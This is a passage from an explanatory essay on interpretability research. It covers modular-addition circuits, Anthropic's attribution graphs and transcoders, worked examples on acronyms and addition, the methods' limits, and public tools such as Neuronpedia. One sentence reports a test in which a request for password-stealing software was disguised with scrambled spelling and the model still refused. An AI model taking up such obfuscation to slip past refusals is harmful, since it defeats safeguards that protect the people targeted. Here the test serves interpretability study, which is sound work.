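Looking at neurons one by one can also make networks seem more different than they are. Researchers had described two algorithms for modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza", and which one a transformer used appeared to depend on how it combined its inputs. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated all the neurons that shared a frequency as one object. They found that networks of both supposed types arranged the sums in nearly the same disc, and that two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group of neurons they examined. The 2023 article also grouped neurons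 by frequency before drawing its stars, which may be why it avoided this problem.

### From small models to larger ones

Pearce and colleagues propose repeating their procedure on larger models. Researchers would train a simpler model with more structure built in, use it to explain a puzzling part of the larger model, and continue from there. Pearce and colleagues think this could complement efforts to have large models explain smaller ones, and might eventually reveal patterns that help automate the search for algorithms.

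The LessWrong post expresses more doubt. Its writer was surprised that the construction had taken so long to find, since many people had studied the problem for 18 months and the task was about as simple as possible. They thought it worth trying to extend mechanistic interpretability to more complex models but were "less sure extracting crisp explanations will be possible". According to the post, the general solution to modular addition was hard to work out even without superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. The post uses "I" under a joint byline, so these doubts can't safely be credited to Pearce alone.

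Nanda, reviewing his own *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, wrote that interpretation had been unusually easy because the model was small and the task was clean. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that small size alone does not make a model easy to interpret. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. Researchers can use a known symmetry in modular addition to choose which transform to try, but they have no such guide for most of what a language model does. The attribution graphs that Pearce later worked on start from features of a language model's activity, because no one could read a model of that size weight by weight.

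Building structure into a model can make it easier to read, but Pearce also had reservations about that. *Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs* describes training small networks that could be drawn as simple graphs, partly by giving them a custom activation function, which does the job ReLU does in the addition network. Pearce commented that this "almost feels like cheating", since he wanted the model to find the structures first, but added that doing everything at once might be too hard. The five-neuron network had similar help, because its makers supplied the circle. But they did this only to learn what to look for, and then found the star in a network that had learned the circle itself.

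## What does an interactive interface add when the model is large?

A language model is too large for a heatmap of all its weights like the one in the grokking article. In their 2025 work on circuit tracing, Pearce and his colleagues at Anthropic instead studied a model's activity on one prompt at a time. Even that was too much to see at once, so they built an interface for exploring it piece by piece.

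### From neurons to a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between token positions, while its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position.

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to match the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features instead of neurons, while keeping few features active. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, the largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

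With the transcoder in place, the 18-layer model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were chosen because the original had answered them correctly but without great confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The substitute model then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may not follow the same steps.

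An attribution graph maps how the substitute model reaches its output. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error corrections and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of its connection to *t*. The formula resembles the attribution estimate in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but here the contributions add up exactly. With attention fixed and the transcoder replacing the MLP layers, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

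### Too much to look at

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which matter, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output through every path that leads there. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. Since *A*² gives the strength of two-step paths, *A*³ of three-step paths and so on, the total influence is

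*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. They chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. A looser setting raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes.

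Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The team designed its interface to let researchers trace important paths, return to nodes and paths they had already explored, and see the details of a feature when they needed them. The team found the raw graphs of little use without such an interface.

A researcher may need to read dozens of text excerpts to understand a single node, which is too much text to print for every node at once. In his basketball chart, Pearce could avoid hover labels by printing every player's name.

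The paper lists the interactive graph interface as a separate area of work in its author contributions. Pearce's career makes him an obvious candidate for that work, but he is credited as a core contributor to the whole paper, which doesn't show what he did on the interface.

### Tracing an acronym

In the paper's main worked example, the researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it continued with "DAG". They had made up the organization, so the model probably hadn't memorized the acronym.

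A researcher can start at the output and follow the strongest edges back. Some features promote saying "DAG", and others promote "DA" or a single letter in a particular position. Features further back respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

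When a researcher inspects a feature, the interface shows excerpts from other texts in which the feature was active, with highlighting to show how strongly it was active. It also shows which next tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Features that respond to one word or promote one word are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, so the researcher may also need to check what they connect to.

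Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features influence the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into a supernode. A diagram of only the supernodes is small enough to read, and it suggests the hypothesis that the model finds the first letter of each word separately, then combines the letters.

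To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode in the original model and measured the effect on the other supernodes. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA".

Part of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, an edge already measures one feature's direct effect on another. Suppressing the first feature therefore nearly always weakens the second. The harder test is whether the effect carries through to later features and the output. Suppressing the one feature for saying A in the second position had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers made the intervention five times stronger. For each intervention, they also chose the range of layers where it had the largest effect.

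In a broader test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs are useful for choosing experiments. But in a more general comparison, the substitute model's responses to interventions diverged increasingly from the original model's over later layers.

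### Mistaking 6 + 9 for 5

People can also misread what a feature does. When the team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it thought at first that one feature represented sums ending in 5, based on what came next in the text excerpts. The feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it would not respond to 32 + 53, although that sum also ends in 5.

For addition, the researchers checked what each feature responds to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a square, with one number along each side. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, because all the pairs on a diagonal have the same sum. A feature that depends on the numbers' final digits produces a regular grid. The plot covers every case in the range, while the excerpts are only a sample. Moving from excerpts to the plot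 is an example of what Victor calls climbing the ladder of abstraction.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a feature like the one for 6 and 9. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be a feature's total input for the sum *a* + *b*, with the feature active when the total is above zero. If each number makes its own contribution to the total, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. This means a feature computed in a single step from the separate numbers can't pick out exactly the sums that make 5. The model needs intermediate features that recognize particular combinations.

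Interventions supported this account, but not in every detail. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. There is therefore better evidence that the model handles tens and final digits separately than there is for any explanation of its exact wrong answers.

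For most features, researchers can't plot every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues worried that their labels must be much worse for the many closely related features involved in refusing a request.

### What the graph can't show

Even a perfect reader of the graph would miss whatever it leaves out. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that name because it came after "Aunt", since the researchers fixed the attention patterns. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed the model picking up the letter beside 1945, but not how it had identified 1945 as the correct answer.

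Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace them back any further. In one test, the team disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

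By default, the graph also omits inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people can suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what keeps these "can't answer" features inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

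The team says a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes but usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture, not counting follow-up experiments.

The team relied on people because the automatic methods it tried were worse. It sometimes started with machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. It also tried to form supernodes automatically, for instance by clustering features with similar connections, but no method could produce all the groupings it needed.

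This was a good reason to work by hand in early 2025, but it doesn't show that the results were accurate. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping is laborious and probably loses information. They didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge. Readers can do this in the interactive graphs by opening a supernode and inspecting the features inside, but the public interface lacks some of the analysis tools the team used.

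### Beyond a single prompt

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, provides an outside check. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a behaviour other researchers had already analysed.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues summarized the findings in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire and three other organizations. Goodfire found interpretable features that helped with the task. Some were active only when the starting year was close to 11, while others promoted large numbers regardless of the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. The features were more specialized than the earlier analysis had suggested, probably because of how transcoders are trained. The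 replication shows that the method can find relevant structure outside Anthropic, but also that the structure found depends on the choice of method.

The review also warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric patterns. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup features instead. The circle and star in Pearce's work on grokking were geometric patterns of this kind, and someone with only an attribution graph might have missed them.

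Part of the difficulty is that each graph covers one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues tried to get a more general view from the fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because they joined features that are never active together. The researchers therefore adjusted each connection *V* between features *s* and *t* according to how the two behave across many texts:

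*V* × E[*a*(*s*)*a*(*t*)] / E[*a*(*t*)],

where E means the average. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero.

More of the remaining connections made sense after the adjustment, but it handles suppression badly, because a feature that always silences another is never active alongside it. The researchers did better when they considered only features that matter for addition, where most connections were interpretable. They published an interactive viewer for 2,931 such features in the 18-layer model.

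### Opening the tools to others

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the code library as Anthropic fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website of interpretability tools, where people can generate graphs for their own prompts, then annotate and share them. The library's PyPI listing, *circuit-tracer*, describes its browser interface as the one used in the original papers.

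By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. This shows that people were interested, but not how many of them learned something correct about a model. That month, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also run interventions in the graph interface. A user who suspects that a group of features matters can now test the idea there without writing code.

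Pearce also helped address the missing attention as a co-author of *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. The original paper had already described a difficulty with this approach. How strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each position, so if 100 features are active at each, there are 10,000 pairs to consider. A more complete explanation is therefore harder to display.

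In April 2026, Neuronpedia added another kind of graph that includes attention, for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting an attention feature shows the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. This would help with cases like Aunt Sally, where the original graphs showed which word the model had used but not why.

Anthropic has continued to build visual tools without Pearce as a named author. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It was meant to show how each head behaves across many texts, as feature visualizations had done for features. A month later, Lin and Chanin made it available on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026). In October 2026, Neuronpedia's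 blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab on interface research.

### Can AI systems do the reading?

No one could inspect tens of thousands of attention heads by hand, let alone 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how interpretable their features were, so they could compare transcoders at scale. They also acknowledged that features might one day need to be interpretable only to an AI system. Their preference for human labels dates from March 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would label features.

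Some of the early errors arose because the automated labeller was given too little information. In June 2025, Neuronpedia released a labelling method that also considers which tokens a feature promotes, and reported that it was better at recognizing features that make the model say a particular thing, like those for the letters in "DAG". More information may not always be enough, though. An AI system given only text excerpts could mistake the 6 + 9 feature for one about sums ending in 5, as the researchers did. It would be more useful if it could choose new inputs and test its label on them.

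*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a November 2025 project, automates part of the work of reading attribution graphs by using extra prompts that target a concept in varying contexts. The write-up reports medium confidence in the results for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, but low confidence that they would carry over to larger models or long chains of reasoning. The checks at that stage covered graph metrics and whether the results were stable across prompts. They did not yet include interventions, which would show whether the proposed groups of features affect the model's answers.
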